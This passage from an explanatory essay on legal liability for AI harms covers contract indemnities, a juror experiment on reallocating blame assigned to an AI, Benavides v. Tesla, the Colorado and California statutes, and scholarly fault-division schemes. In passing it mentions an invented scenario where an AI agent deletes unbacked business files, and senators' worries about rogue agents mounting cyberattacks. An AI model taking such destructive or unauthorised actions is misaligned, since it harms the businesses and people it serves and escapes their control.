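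A liability cap works the same way. If the developer's terms cap its liability at the fees the software firm paid in the previous year, the cap limits the software firm's claim but not the patient's. It also doesn't limit the pharmacy chain's claim if the chain has no contract with the developer.

An indemnity protects a developer only if the company that gave it can pay. In the version where the other two companies are insolvent, the developer cannot collect the reimbursement the software firm promised. Indemnities therefore protect a developer well against ordinary claims but badly in the $450,000 case, unless the developer also required its customer to buy insurance.

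Contracts can improve safety when they put the loss on the company that can most cheaply prevent the harm, which in the refill case is the software firm. But they can just as easily put it on the company with the least bargaining power. The European Union's directive keeps such contracts from limiting a victim's claim, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would also stop developers from using contracts to make other firms reimburse them.

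### When jurors blame the AI

Jurors may want to give some of the fault to the assistant itself, which can't be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to that share in an experiment from November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four invented accidents:

- Scammers cloned a woman's voice to fake a kidnapping.
- Someone gave an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend who had kidney problems.
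- A confidential manuscript leaked after an editor put it into an AI system.
- An AI agent deleted business files that had no backup.

In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, the researchers taught them rules such as joint and several liability and contributory negligence, and an on-screen calculator showed how much money each division would produce.

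In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one accident. They did so in 97 of the 389 usable answers. Participants faulted the AI most often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted files, in nearly 40% of answers, and least often for the weight-loss plan, in about 10%.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they moved some of its share to someone other than the deployer in 71 of those 97 answers (73%). That part went to only the user in 31 answers, only the victim in 23 and both in 17. Three participants who first divided the blame for the manuscript in the same way then reassigned it differently.

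| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and cut the deployer's. The 73% includes people like the second participant as well as the third. Blame shifted to the victim or user by more than proportional scaling would produce in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

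The 27% figure is the better measure of blame falling on the wrong people. The 73% figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, which courts still disagree about.

Jurors could have reached the refill percentages by first giving the assistant 20%, the pharmacy chain 48%, the software firm 20%, the developer 4% and the patient 8%, then dropping the assistant and scaling the other four shares up to total 100%. That gives exactly 60%, 25%, 5% and 10%. The patient would have recovered $460,000 if jurors had moved the assistant's whole share to the pharmacy chain instead, or $360,000 if they had moved it to the patient.

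In the last phase, participants rarely changed their answers in a way that changed who had to pay. After participants learned about a legal threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only rules without thresholds. In one of the ten, the participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level that made it liable for the whole award. The participant justified this by assuming the company had promised that the data would be safe, though the scenario contained no such promise.

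Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to reach a rich defendant. The evidence is fairly thin, because the estimated effect of the 51% rule was 6.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −1 to 15. They propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, but they acknowledge that this would do nothing about blame that moves to the victim. The refill patient is both the user and the victim, so blame that moves to either role reduces the award.

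The experiment's most important limit here is that it did not separate the developer from the deployer, so it offers no evidence on how jurors would split 90% of the fault among a pharmacy chain, a software firm and a developer. The researchers reason that two corporations can settle their shares by contract. That is reasonable when both can pay, but if only one is solvent, the patient's recovery in a state with several liability depends on how much fault the jury assigns to that one.

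The study is also limited because its participants all had university degrees, worked alone, and read a short description instead of hearing witnesses and lawyers. No comparison group divided the fault a second time without being told about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

### Tesla and the driver

A Florida jury had to make a similar division of fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

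In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, even though McGee had already settled and wasn't a defendant, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Because Florida uses several liability, Tesla owed only its third of roughly $129 million in losses. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts this at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

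The percentage could still affect the punitive award. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes after the reduction for other people's fault. On that reading, the cap is about $128 million, and it would have been about $39 million if the jury had put Tesla's fault at 10%.

Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla says no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. The plaintiffs' answer was that Tesla had left out three features:

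- limits on the roads where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

The first two concern the conditions in which people use the system, not how well it steers, so in the terms of the refill case they are failures of deployment.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sides with Tesla, warning that manufacturers will drop new safety features if they must pay when reckless people misuse them. This is a serious argument against the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the total, but a weaker one against Tesla's 33% share of the fault. The features the plaintiffs wanted would have made misuse harder, and a manufacturer can reduce its liability by adding them.

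District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

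The victims in *Benavides* weren't using the car, which may have mattered because jurors could hold Tesla liable without rewarding a careless driver. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. The refill patient is somewhere in between, since the patient used the assistant but had no way of knowing what it left out.

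The case is a weaker guide to how jurors would treat an AI supply chain. Tesla designed the driving software, built it into the car and sold the car, so the jury never had to divide fault among a developer, an integrator and a deployer.

### Rules written for AI

In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's earlier AI law with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers lawsuits for unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs or education, when an automated system materially influenced the decision. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law doesn't create new joint and several liability or a new right to sue.

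A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Contract terms that indemnify a company for its own discrimination are void, unless the company is a developer that met its documentation duties and its customer used the system in a way not listed above. Companies can still buy insurance and agree on other contract terms.

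The act wouldn't cover the refill patient, whose claim has nothing to do with discrimination, but its test for developers could be a model for other laws. The test is easy to apply to a tool sold for screening job applicants. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer may document broad abilities and let customers choose the use, and lawyers could then argue about whether the developer "contracted for" a refill assistant. The test would also encourage developers to describe their intended uses narrowly, which helps if the description is honest but helps less if their salespeople ignore it.

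California's rule is broader but leaves more unsettled. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. The pharmacy chain therefore couldn't argue that the assistant acted autonomously, but it could blame the software firm. The law doesn't specify who should take the share of fault that jurors would have given to the AI, so jurors are in the same position as the participants in the second phase of the experiment.

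In the autumn of 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models that people misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. The proposals have not become law. Criminal liability would work very differently from damages, because courts don't divide criminal guilt by percentage and companies usually can't insure against criminal penalties.

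### Dividing by stage, or not dividing at all

Some scholars would divide fault differently. Hilbert, who splits the life of an AI system into five layers, would make each party's share proportional to how much its intentions shaped the harmful output, so a party that intended the result more specifically would bear more of the fault. He compares a developer to a dice maker, who knows which number a loaded die will give but chooses only the odds of a fair one.

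Hilbert's scheme works well for the refill instruction. The developer gave the model a general tendency to follow its customers' instructions, while the software firm wrote an instruction about this particular task, so the software firm should bear more of the fault. The scheme works less well for the missing record, because Hilbert counts a decision to omit safeguards as a deployment choice, and the software firm may never have made such a decision. The scheme also doesn't help to split the 85% that the software firm and the pharmacy chain bear together, since both are in the same layer.

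Hilbert concedes that each party's contribution is hard to prove when many companies build one system. He suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, under which each contributor has to show that its share should be smaller. In the refill case, the companies would have to produce their logs, which would help the developer.

He also mentions pooled funds, such as the US program that uses a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund like that can pay the patient without a long dispute over percentages of fault, but a careful software firm would pay as much into it as a careless one unless the tax varied with each firm's record.

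*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes holding doctors, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI strictly liable as a single unit, so that a patient wouldn't have to work out who did what. It argues that this would help patients recover damages and give everyone involved a strong reason to take care.

The first claim is convincing, and the second depends on how the group divides its losses. In the earlier invented figures, an interaction check cost $400,000 a year and prevented $1.5 million of the $2 million in yearly injuries. Suppose the software firm always paid 25% of the group's losses, however careful it was. The check would save the firm $375,000 a year, so the firm would lose money by installing it, even though the check prevents losses of nearly four times its cost.

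Fault-based division avoids this. Without the check, the software firm would pay 25% of $2 million, or $500,000 a year. If the missing check was the firm's only mistake, installing it would reduce that payment to zero, so the firm would install it.

The members of a common enterprise could reach the same result by bargaining, because the check would save them a combined $1.1 million a year. A hospital and its main supplier could probably agree on that. A developer is much less likely to negotiate safety measures with each of 100,000 customers, most of which it knows only as accounts. It would more likely raise prices for everyone or ban medical uses, and either would hurt careful software firms because of the careless ones.
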